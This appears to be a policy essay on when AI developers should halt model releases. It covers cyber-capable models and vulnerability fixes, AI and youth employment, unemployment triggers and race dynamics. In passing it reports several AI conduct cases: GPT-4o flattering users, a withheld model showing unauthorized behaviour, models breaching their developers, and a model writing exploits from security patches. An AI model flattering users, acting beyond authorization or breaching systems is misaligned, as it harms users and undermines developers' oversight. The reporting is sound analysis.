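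The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, calls the project a "fantastic PR move" and complains that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that outsiders have to trust Anthropic's numbers. The complaint about fixes came early, since developers customarily get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But Anthropic's public records still showed few fixes in late summer, nearly five months after the launch, when Garrity (2026) reviewed them in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. The total had risen to 26,153 findings, of which Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 as fixed and its detailed ledger listed only 202.

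Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, but anyone can check his counts. He also found that Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws as high or critical, but the software's maintainers agreed with that rating for only 51.3%. So the backlog is less alarming than it looks from the raw total. But even by the dashboard's higher figure, only 1.6% of everything Claude had found had been fixed.

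How long the head start lasted depends on what counts as a comparable model.

| Date in 2026 | What became available | Time since 7 April | How it compares with Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April | GPT-5.5, through OpenAI's servers | 16 days | Close to an early version, but clearly weaker at exploits than the version Anthropic's partners used |
| 9 June | Anthropic's Mythos 5, with limits on access to its hacking abilities | 9 weeks | Modestly better |
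| Late August | GLM-5.3, as open weights, on Z.ai's planned schedule | About 20 weeks | Weaker on Epoch AI's hacking index |

In May, Anthropic said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing models like Mythos Preview. A week later, *Anthropic May Open Mythos Cyber AI to the Public Within Weeks* (Curry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had built much stronger safeguards. After Mythos 5 came out, Anthropic let business customers use it to scan their own code and offered $35 million in credits to people fixing open-source software (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). A government suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, covered in a later section, complicates this timeline. By October, Anthropic had three levels of access for security professionals, with fewer blocks on advanced hacking work.

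Attackers who wanted a model as good as Mythos Preview without any safeguards had to wait much longer than nine weeks. As of mid-October, more than six months after the announcement, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index was still weaker. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, so if open-weight developers keep improving at their usual pace, they will need until about the middle of 2027 to match it. A lag of six to seven months alone would have put an equivalent in October or November. Daily AI Bites' *Anthropic's Mythos Preview* quotes Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, as expecting other companies to match it within a few months and Chinese open-weight models to follow a year to eighteen months after that.

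A few months' head start was very useful to companies like Mozilla, which could check and fix hundreds of flaws in their own code and send the fixes to users automatically. It was far less useful to the volunteers who maintain much of the open-source software that everyone depends on. They have too few people to check and fix bugs, so more time alone wouldn't help them much. A developer that wants its halt to protect them should probably pay for more people as well as for use of the model.

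Fixing the flaws can create a new danger, because when an open-source project publishes a fix, attackers can study the change to work out the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't updated. In a report published on 29 October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could do this with Firefox. Using security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users, it built working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A model weaker than Mythos Preview can therefore exploit flaws that Mythos Preview helped to find, and users are protected only once they have installed the fixes.

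A rough calculation shows how much the delay might have saved. Anthropic suggests that cybercrime costs the world around $500 billion a year, or about $87 billion every nine weeks. If giving everyone Mythos Preview in April, without effective safeguards, had raised that cost by 5% until June, the delay would have prevented about $4.3 billion in damage. At 0.5%, it would have prevented about $430 million, more than the $104 million that Anthropic committed to the project. The percentages are invented, and the calculation leaves out what other users lost by not having the model. It also assumes that criminals didn't do the same damage later. If they attacked the same unfixed flaws once they had a good enough model, the delay only postponed much of that damage.

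### What would show that a halt prevented harm

Nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April. GPT-5.5's launch didn't lead to a catastrophe, which some people took as a sign that the fears were exaggerated. This is weak evidence, because GPT-5.5 was worse than Mythos Preview at exploits and attackers would have had to use it on OpenAI's servers.

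Better evidence could come from the flaws that defenders fixed during the head start. On 7 April, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of many flaws it hadn't yet disclosed. A hash doesn't reveal the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can use the hash to confirm that Anthropic knew about the flaw in April. When an open-weight model as good as Mythos Preview appears, researchers could run it on the unfixed versions of the same software. If it finds most of the flaws and writes working exploits for them, attackers could have done the same with Mythos Preview.

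That would show that the danger was real, but not that anyone would have acted on it. To show that someone would have, researchers would need records of actual attacks. Suppose that after the open-weight model came out, attackers tried to exploit flaws that defenders had fixed during the delay, and broke into organizations that had not installed the fixes but failed against those that had. Researchers could then count the failed attempts directly as attacks that the head start had stopped. Organizations that update quickly tend to have better security in general, so researchers would have to account for this, perhaps by comparing attacks on flaws from before and after the delay within the same organizations.

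Other results would count against the halt. If attackers were already using most of these flaws before April, withholding the model made little difference. The same would be true if successful attacks did not rise after an open-weight equivalent arrived, even against organizations that hadn't installed the fixes. Developers and security companies hold most of the records needed to check this, but Garrity's difficulty in reconciling Anthropic's counts suggests that they would first have to keep better records.

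For biology, researchers could repeat Hong and colleagues' trial with current models and more participants, including some with laboratory training, before a developer decides on a release. If people with the model still did no better than those without it, the risk of biological misuse would hardly justify withholding it. If they did much better, the developer would have a reason to wait, but the experience with Mythos Preview would be a poor guide to how much waiting would help, because protection against a virus can't be sent out automatically like a software update.

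## How much social and economic disruption would justify a halt?

Before a release, testers can check whether a model can break into a computer network, but not how many people it will put out of work. Even so, OpenAI listed social and economic disruption in 2023 as a possible reason to change its release plans, though it didn't say how much disruption would justify a change.

### No threshold for lost jobs

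OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has no threshold for job losses or any other economic harm. OpenAI also listed risks it was still studying, such as nuclear threats and models that copy themselves, but job losses weren't on that list either.

Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks appear to have the same gap. In the Windows on Theory post *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, cites all three companies' policies as examples that consider catastrophic misuse, mainly cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. He was only giving examples, so the other two companies' policies may still mention jobs. Barak expects governments to deal with the problem if AI causes "widespread economic pain to most voters".

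OpenAI's criteria for choosing which risks to track make a threshold for job losses unlikely. Among other things, a risk has to be severe, net new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. For financial harm, "severe" means at least $1 billion in losses from a single incident. If 20,000 people each lost a $50,000 salary for a year, they would lose $1 billion in total. But hundreds of employers would have made those cuts on different days, so the losses would not count as a single incident.

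It is also hard to show that a new model causes job losses that would not have happened anyway, because companies could already replace workers with older software or move their jobs abroad. And job losses usually build up slowly enough for governments to respond with benefits and retraining.

An economy can recover from a few bad years of hiring, but people who start their careers in those years may not catch up. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) cites earlier research on this lasting damage, which economists call scarring. Some slow economic harms would meet OpenAI's last criterion if it applied "irremediable" to individual careers rather than to the economy as a whole.

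The same criteria probably explain why OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework in 2025, although it gave no specific reason in its announcement. An influence campaign usually works through many messages over weeks or months, and a company can ban the accounts behind it once it notices. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through the Model Spec (its rules for how models should behave), limits on political uses of its tools, and investigations of influence operations.

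### What has happened to young workers

The strongest evidence that AI may already be reducing employment comes from American payroll records. The Stanford study *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used data from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees at a time. It sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do.

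Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. More experienced workers show no similar gap, and total employment at the firms studied rose by about 6%.

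Some details fit the idea that AI is responsible. Firms hired fewer young people but didn't dismiss more of them. Employment fell most in occupations where people mostly have the AI model Claude do tasks for them, and it was flat or rising in those where people use Claude more as an assistant.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues then checked whether other differences between occupations could explain the result. They compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth at firms they could follow back to 2018.

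| What the comparison takes into account | Change in employment of 22-to-25-year-olds, relative to the least exposed jobs |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Working from home | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 (could be chance) |

Education makes the biggest difference. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, in which case AI is being wrongly blamed. Or AI may have hurt graduates in particular, since language models are good at the textbook knowledge that new graduates bring to a job. The payroll data can't show which explanation is right. Exposed and unexposed jobs had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore call their findings descriptive and don't claim that AI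 caused the gap.

Lambert and Schindler think working from home is a more likely cause of the fall in junior hiring than AI. They studied 243 million new hires recorded in résumés and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Jobs that AI can do are mostly jobs that people can do from home, so a study that measures exposure to only one may pick up the effect of the other. When they measured each separately, high exposure to either predicted a fall of around five percentage points in the share of new hires who are junior. When they included both in the same calculation, the effect of working from home remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

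Their explanation is that managers find it harder to supervise and train beginners who aren't in the office. In a separate test, they found that firms that advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later shifted their hiring towards experienced people.

The timing also supports them. The Harvard economist David Deming points out in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that junior hiring started to fall in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT came out. AI can't have started that decline, though it could have made it worse later. Deming suspects that remote work made junior jobs easier for AI to do by breaking them into routine tasks.

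The two studies' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work, most of the gap they had found remained. But they counted the young people employed in each occupation, while Lambert and Schindler measured how many new hires were junior. Their data also end in 2025, before the latest widening of the gap, and they say their results don't rule out large effects of AI on the labour market.

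Most evidence on the rise in young graduates' unemployment suggests causes other than AI. An analysis by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that remote work helped explain the rise and that AI didn't, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, reports in *Class of 2026* that unemployment has risen over three years among young people with and without degrees. Those without degrees are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI, so a general hiring slump probably explains part of the rise.

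Official US figures show no mass unemployment. The unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, and first-time claims for unemployment benefits had just reached their lowest level in more than 57 years, according to The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%*. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, but the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026) credits AI spending with boosting hiring in factories and construction.

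Employers increasingly blame AI for layoffs. They cited it as the reason for 142,393 of the job cuts they announced between January and November 2026, or 21% of the total, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). That was 160% more than a year earlier, although total announced cuts fell by 41%, as the *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) shows. In November the companies citing AI included insurers and makers of consumer products as well as technology firms. These figures rely on companies' own explanations, and a company may prefer to blame AI rather than admit that sales are weak. Even if every employer is right, the cuts amount to less than 0.1% of the American labour force.

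Announced cuts don't include people whom companies never hired, but the payroll data give a rough upper limit on the number of jobs lost that way. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. If AI caused the whole 21-point difference in growth between exposed and unexposed jobs, the loss is at most about 1.2% of all jobs at these firms (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21). The true figure could be close to zero. AI has probably made it harder for some young people to start a career, but nobody has shown that it has caused large job losses across the economy.

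### Why slower adoption can help

Even a technology that makes a country richer can arrive too fast for the workers it replaces. *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2022) examines when a government should slow such a change down. The answer depends on how quickly workers can move to other jobs. When moving takes years, a slower change gives more people time to leave before the disruption is at its worst, but if everyone could move overnight, slowing the technology would only delay its benefits.

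Suppose 100 people do a job that a new AI system can do more cheaply, and 20 of them find equally good work elsewhere each year. If firms adopt the system at once, pay in the old job immediately falls by $20,000 a year. If they adopt it gradually, pay falls by $4,000 in the first year, $8,000 in the second, and so on. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Year | People still in the old job | Their total loss if adoption is immediate | Their total loss if adoption is gradual |
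|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | $2.0 million | $0.40 million |
| 2 | 80 | $1.6 million | $0.64 million |
| 3 | 60 | $1.2 million | $0.72 million |
| 4 | 40 | $0.8 million | $0.64 million |
| 5 | 20 | $0.4 million | $0.40 million |
| Total | | $6.0 million | $2.8 million |

Gradual adoption saves these workers $3.2 million, because few of them are still in the job by the time the pay cut is large. But firms and their customers gain less. Suppose they gain whatever the workers lose, plus $0.8 million a year in extra output once adoption is complete. Over five years, they then gain $10 million from immediate adoption, but only $5.2 million from gradual adoption if the extra output also arrives gradually.

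Slowing down therefore costs other people $4.8 million and saves the workers $3.2 million. It is worth doing only if a dollar lost by one of these workers matters more than $1.50 gained by other people. That is plausible when the workers lose a large part of their income and the gains are small amounts spread over many customers. If the workers already had generous insurance, or the technology were much more productive, immediate adoption would be better.

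Lehr and Restrepo recommend a temporary tax on the new technology that starts high enough to slow adoption and later falls to zero. Their formulas for the size of the tax account for existing income taxes and assistance programmes, and for workers making less effort to move if the change is slower. They apply the formulas to Chinese import competition and the automation of routine jobs. They also find that Colombia should have opened its economy to trade more gradually after 1990.

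Other models lead to different conclusions about taxes. *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation* finds that workers would do best if the government lowered taxes on capital during the transition, though their gain would be equivalent to only 0.7% more consumption. The study covers taxes on capital in general, so it doesn't rule out a tax aimed specifically at automation that replaces workers.

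Lehr and Restrepo's argument only weakly supports halting releases. A tax can apply to every company that replaces workers with AI, whoever made the model, and it raises money that a government can spend on those workers. Withholding a model raises no money and blocks uses that help people do their jobs, and employers can still replace workers with a rival's model or an older one.

A developer could come closer to the recommended policy by charging a high price at first for AI agents that do a whole job, then lowering it over two or three years. Employers would adopt the agents more slowly. However, rivals could undercut the developer, and it would keep the extra revenue unless it gave some to displaced workers.

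### How late an unemployment trigger would fire

Suppose a developer promises to stop releasing models once unemployment rises too far. It compares the average rate over the past three months with the lowest such average of the past year, and stops if the difference reaches half a percentage point. (The economist Claudia Sahm proposed a similar rule for sending payments to households in a recession.)

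In this hypothetical example, unemployment is steady at 4.0% until January, when AI starts adding 0.1 percentage points every month. Employers take a year to build a newly released model into their work. The number of people is based on the current labour force of about 170.5 million.

| When | Unemployment rate | Extra people out of work | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| December | 4.0% | None | Job losses have not started |
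| June | 4.6% | 1.0 million | The three-month average reaches 4.5% |
| Early July | 4.6% (June's figure) | 1.0 million | The government publishes the June rate, and the developer stops releasing models |
| The following June | 5.8% | 3.1 million | Employers finish adopting the models released before the halt |

In this example, the trigger fires six months after the job losses begin, and the halt makes no difference for another year because employers are still adopting models they already have. By the time the halt starts to help, AI has put about three times as many people out of work as when it began. A government could help laid-off workers much sooner by raising their benefits in July.

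The delay would be longer if the losses affected only one group. The gap for young workers in exposed jobs had reached 19% by June 2026, but the national unemployment rate that November was lower than a year earlier, so this trigger would not have fired. Unemployment can also fall because people stop looking for work, since the government then no longer counts them as unemployed. The labour force shrank by about a million in the year to November 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%*, though retirement and tighter immigration may explain much of that.

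Unemployment data can be missing or later revised. A government shutdown in late 2025 left the United States without an unemployment rate for October, as Fox Business' *US added 64K jobs in November after losing 105K in October* reports. A developer using the three-month rule would have had to decide how to handle the missing month. The government first put November's rate at 4.6% but has since revised it to 4.5%, so a trigger set at 4.6% would have fired on the initial figure but not on the revised one.

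A trigger based on young workers in exposed jobs would fire earlier, and the Stanford researchers plan to update that measure every month. But the result depends on how they calculate it. In August 2025 they reported a 13% decline, while their current, simpler method gives 15% for the same period. A developer with a 15% trigger would have had to stop releasing models under the current method but not under the earlier one.

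The bigger problem with an early trigger is that it could halt releases for the wrong reason. If remote work caused most of the gap, a halt would deprive people of a useful model and young workers would still struggle to find jobs. Support for the unemployed doesn't have this problem, because a 23-year-old who can't find work needs help with the rent whether the cause is AI, remote work or interest rates.

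### Support that starts automatically

In April 2026 OpenAI published a paper of policy proposals, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. One proposal is for cash payments, training and wage insurance that expand automatically "when AI-driven disruption exceeds defined thresholds", according to OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*. (Wage insurance replaces part of the lost pay when somebody has to take a worse-paid job.) AlgeriaTech's *A 13-Page Blueprint for the Intelligence Age* explains that the extra support would shrink as the labour market recovered. Legislators would have to agree on the rules only once, before the emergency.

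None of the 20 ideas in OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) is for a developer to slow its releases when people lose their jobs. The summary of the ideas doesn't say what the thresholds should be or how to measure disruption. OpenAI calls the ideas "early and exploratory", and in August it announced grants to 14 independent projects to develop this kind of policy.

Goldman (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* that some critics called the paper a cover for "regulatory nihilism". OpenAI does have an interest in leaving disruption to governments. But governments are better placed to handle it, since they can tax every AI company, pay people who have never used an AI product, and change the policy if voters dislike it.

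Limiting the support to "AI-driven" unemployment could make it much less useful. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* compares the proposal to Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition, and criticizes that programme's restrictive eligibility rules. If economists with hundreds of millions of hiring records can't agree on whether AI is the cause, an unemployed graduate has little hope of proving it. It would be simpler to use a measure of AI disruption to decide when the extra support starts, and then pay everyone who is out of work. Searchlight also wants AI companies to contribute to the cost.

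### When a developer should act itself

Developers sometimes reverse a release because of social harm. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said the new version could also validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

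Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because its other tests looked good and people who tried the update seemed to like it. Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat problems of this kind as reasons to block a launch. It was able to act even though its Preparedness Framework had no threshold for flattery.

But this was an easy case. Users noticed the problem within days, it clearly came from one update, and OpenAI had an earlier version ready. Users lost very little when it went back. Job losses may take years to appear and have several possible causes, and an employer that has reorganized its work around AI won't necessarily rehire people when a developer withdraws the latest model.

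A developer would have a stronger reason to delay a release if a single product threatened many jobs at once. Suppose a company is about to release an AI agent that can handle almost any customer service call, and no rival has anything similar. The company can tell from its sales contracts that its business customers plan to replace 300,000 people within three months. If it postponed the release by six months and announced why, workers could start looking for other jobs and governments could prepare support.

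The company could also limit how many calls the agent handles and raise the limit each month, which would spread out the job losses while still making the product available. Either measure would work only until a rival released a similar agent. After that, slowing adoption would require a tax or a rule that applied to both companies.

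## Does a release speed up a race, and does a halt slow it?

Competition between AI developers becomes an unsafe race when they cut safety work, for example by skipping two weeks of tests, because they fear losing the lead. Speed alone doesn't make it unsafe, since a company that speeds up by buying more chips can still test its models as carefully as before.

In its 2023 statement, OpenAI assumes that a release can make rivals hurry. Anyone who wants to halt for this reason must also believe that a halt would slow rivals down, or at least keep them from hurrying more. The second belief doesn't follow from the first. A company may rush to catch up when a rival launches a better model, and rush just as hard when the rival pauses, because it now has a chance to take the lead.

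### A simple model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the race as a game between teams that each want to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

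A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose team A has a capability of 1.0, team B has 0.6, both know this, and enmity is 1. If A chose total safety, its score would be 0, and B could win with any safety level below 0.6. A therefore cuts its safety to 0.4, which raises its score to 0.6. B can't beat that score even with no precautions, so A wins, with a 60% chance of disaster.

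If enmity is only 0.5, A can raise its safety to 0.8. Its score drops to 0.2, so B could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.4, but B has no reason to do so. Winning would give B a 40% chance of a success worth 1, and losing gives it an 80% chance of a success worth 0.5, so both have an expected value of 0.4. The chance of disaster falls to 20%.

In both cases, A's safety level is the gap between the teams divided by their enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If B improved from 0.6 to 0.8 while enmity stayed at 1, A would still win, but it would cut its safety from 0.4 to 0.2, raising the chance of disaster from 60% to 80%.

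If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all of them choose the same safety level, s. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, where n is the number of teams, and in that case the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The expected gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(e × n).

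The next table gives the average chance of disaster when µ is 1.5, calculated from the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

More enmity between teams always makes a disaster more likely. More teams usually do too, but they can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because the winner is then likely to be a strong team that had no need to take risks. Surprisingly, knowledge about capabilities is also dangerous, because teams that know they are weak take more risks, and a leader that sees a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

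This game has no releases, and each team chooses only once. Still, a release could change several of the game's inputs. It shows rivals how good a developer's technology is, it may attract new companies, and it may help weaker ones catch up by copying. A later halt wouldn't reverse these effects, because rivals would keep what they had learned. Enmity between teams is easier to reduce. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the same game to study a promise by companies to share extraordinary profits, which would give the losers some benefit from a rival's success.

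### Does a bigger disaster make developers careful?

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, developers are more careful when the possible disaster is worse. Suppose winning is worth 100 to a team, while losing and a disaster are both worth 0. Losing is then as bad as a disaster, so enmity is 1. If a disaster is worth −900 instead, losing is 100 worse than winning and a disaster is 1,000 worse, so enmity is 0.1. In the example with teams A and B, A could then choose total safety and still win.

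*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds instead that companies in its model launch early, as if there were no risk, however large the catastrophe would be. A catastrophe would hit both a company and its rival, whichever caused it, so a company that expects its rival to launch anyway can't protect itself by waiting and would only give up the prize.

The two models reach different conclusions because Armstrong and colleagues assume the danger depends on the winner's precautions, so a careful winner can prevent the disaster. A developer that believes this has a reason to try to win and to take precautions, while one that thinks somebody else will cause the disaster anyway has little reason to be careful. Wrongly holding the second belief is more dangerous, because companies that share it will create the race they expect.

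Some harms also fall mainly on the company responsible. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which only the careless developer suffers the setback, which gives developers a selfish reason to be careful. The harm from real accidents can fall on the developer or on others. The Hugging Face breach hurt another company, but OpenAI also lost weeks of training, and the breach contributed to a lawsuit.

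### OpenAI's forecasts before GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* uses the term "acceleration risk" for the danger that racing would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring advanced AI sooner. Before launching GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI recruited people with good records in forecasting competitions to predict how changes to the launch's timing, publicity and commercial plan would affect concrete signs of acceleration.

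The forecasters predicted that delaying GPT-4 by another six months would reduce acceleration, as would publicizing it more quietly than GPT-3. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work before launch, partly because of concern about acceleration, and it released the model without the extra delay. The system card justifies the launch only in general terms, as a balance between reducing risk, enabling good uses and learning from deployment.

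This study measured what forecasters expected rather than what rivals did. OpenAI gave no figures for the predicted effect, didn't list the signs of acceleration that the forecasters considered, and called its method "still experimental". The size of the effect matters because waiting six more months would not have been worthwhile if it delayed rivals' launches by a week, but might have been if it delayed them by three months. OpenAI could have published the forecasts with dates so that anyone could check them a year later.

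OpenAI also found that GPT-4 would probably affect other countries mostly by increasing demand there for competing products. More demand would attract more developers, which usually raises the risk in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. OpenAI had learned from recent launches, presumably including ChatGPT, that keeping publicity quiet has a limited effect when a product gives people new abilities that are easy to use.

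### How ChatGPT affected Google

ChatGPT is the clearest example of a release that made rivals hurry. OpenAI launched it in November 2022 as a "research preview". Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had spent little time at the company since 2019, but they soon met executives to discuss ChatGPT. They approved plans to add chatbot features to Google's search engine, a business worth $149 billion, according to Deccan Herald. Google also asked one of its AI teams in an internal memo to "prioritize working on a response to ChatGPT", Fortune (2023) reports, though a spokesperson said the company was still testing its technology to make sure it was helpful and safe.

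Evidence also suggests that Google wanted to shorten its safety work. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* (2023) reported that Google declared a "code red" over launching AI products and proposed a "green lane" to speed up its reviews of possible harms. According to a Google presentation seen by the *New York Times*, the company would "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted in a release. At Meta, employees circulated memos urging the company to approve AI products faster.

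In March 2023, two employees whose job was to review AI products tried to stop the launch of Google's chatbot because they thought it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution* reports that Google launched it anyway, about six weeks after Microsoft presented its own.

These reports rely partly on unnamed employees, and unhappy employees are more likely to talk to journalists. A faster review also isn't necessarily worse. But a company that overrules its reviewers while declaring an emergency about a competitor fits the definition of an unsafe race well.

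Communications Today also reports that Microsoft employees raised similar concerns around May 2022 about the technology behind a planned Microsoft chatbot. That was about six months before ChatGPT came out, so Microsoft was already prepared to take some of these risks, although ChatGPT may have made it move faster.

OpenAI based ChatGPT on GPT-3.5, a model that some of its customers were already using, so a test of dangerous abilities would probably have found little new. ChatGPT's novelty was that it made the model free and simple to use, which drew enormous public attention. A capability threshold would therefore have missed the risk that the release would start a race. A developer that wants to avoid starting one has to consider the product and the publicity as well as the model.

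### Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude

Anthropic had an early version of its chatbot, Claude, before ChatGPT came out, but didn't release it until March 2023. According to NDTV, Amodei has since said that an earlier release could have pushed other companies to launch models without proper safety checks, and that Anthropic gave up the lead in the market by waiting.

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares this decision with OpenAI's behaviour. It is about costly signals: promises or actions that convince other people because the sender pays a price for backing out. CSET distinguishes four kinds:

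- A company ties its hands by making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break.
- It accepts sunk costs at the start, for example by building expensive testing facilities.
- It takes on instalment costs, which it will have to keep paying in the future.
- It pays reducible costs up front but may recover them later, as with investments in models that are easier to interpret.

The report counts Anthropic's delay as an instalment cost, because the company gave up revenue it could have earned in the meantime. It says the delay avoided the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to cause. It also treats the *GPT-4 System Card* as a signal, though a less successful one. The card impressed researchers, but ChatGPT's launch four months earlier had already given most people a different idea of OpenAI's priorities.

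A company may not welcome a report that finds a rival's restraint more convincing than its own. Helen Toner co-wrote this report while she was on OpenAI's board, and according to Axios (2023), the media described it as one source of tension between the board and Altman. The board removed Altman that November, and he was later reinstated.

Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude is good evidence that the company would give up money to be careful, but it does little to show that a halt slows a race, since OpenAI launched ChatGPT anyway. Rivals that didn't know about Claude couldn't respond to the delay. If OpenAI did know about Claude, as some people have speculated, it already had a reason to hurry. To slow rivals down, Anthropic would probably have had to announce that it was waiting and persuade them to wait too.

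In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it no longer made sense to make "unilateral commitments if competitors are blazing ahead", The Next Web reports. His statement is direct testimony that competition can weaken a safety promise, although he was describing the race in general and not a response to one release.

### Did rivals slow down when OpenAI paused in 2026?

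OpenAI's pauses between July and October 2026 are a weak test of whether a halt slows rivals. The two main training pauses lasted two weeks and eleven days, and between them OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most dangerous model yet. Rivals therefore had little reason to think it was leaving the race.

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra was a clearer signal because the company gave up a planned release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Beaumont, the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behaviour. Rivals also learned from the announcement that they had more time, which some might use for safety work and others to overtake OpenAI.

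In August, Anthropic saw no need for a pause like OpenAI's, and it postponed its own pretraining only at the end of November. OpenAI's example may have made that decision easier. But by then OpenAI had been training again for two months, and both companies had breaches by their own models to worry about, so they might have become more cautious independently.

Z.ai is the best example of a Chinese developer that waited. It delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, at roughly the same time as OpenAI's first pause, but it did so because the model was unexpectedly good at hacking. Neither case shows that OpenAI's pause caused a rival to slow down.

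Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), written before the pauses, argued that OpenAI and Anthropic were setting the pace, and that Google, Meta and xAI were failing to keep up despite spending billions. On that view, Anthropic's response matters more than that of other rivals. The piece also suggested that Chinese progress might slow if both leaders slowed, because Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models and concentrate on tasks where those models have succeeded.

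OpenAI's training pauses barely tested whether a halt slows a race, because imitators could keep learning from the models OpenAI was still selling. They would have lost more if OpenAI had stopped releasing new models for a year.

### How much a rival would have to change

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a rival's behaviour isn't fixed, because racing makes opponents more likely to race. People who favour racing treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. A standard set of invented payoffs shows how the calculation changes if one side's choice affects the other's.

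| | The rival halts | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Your company halts | 3 | 1 |
| Your company races | 4 | 2 |

Whatever the rival does, your company gains one point by racing. But suppose the rival is 90% likely to race if you race and only 30% likely to race if you halt. Racing is worth 2.2 points on average (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4), and halting is worth 2.4 (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3). With these payoffs, halting is the better choice if it lowers the rival's chance of racing by more than 50 percentage points.

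That is a large change for one announcement to cause, and nothing that happened in 2026 shows an effect of that size. A smaller change could be enough for a company that cared more about avoiding a disaster than about winning, because its payoffs would be different. Such payoffs might even remove the dilemma. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

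### What a pause costs when leads are short

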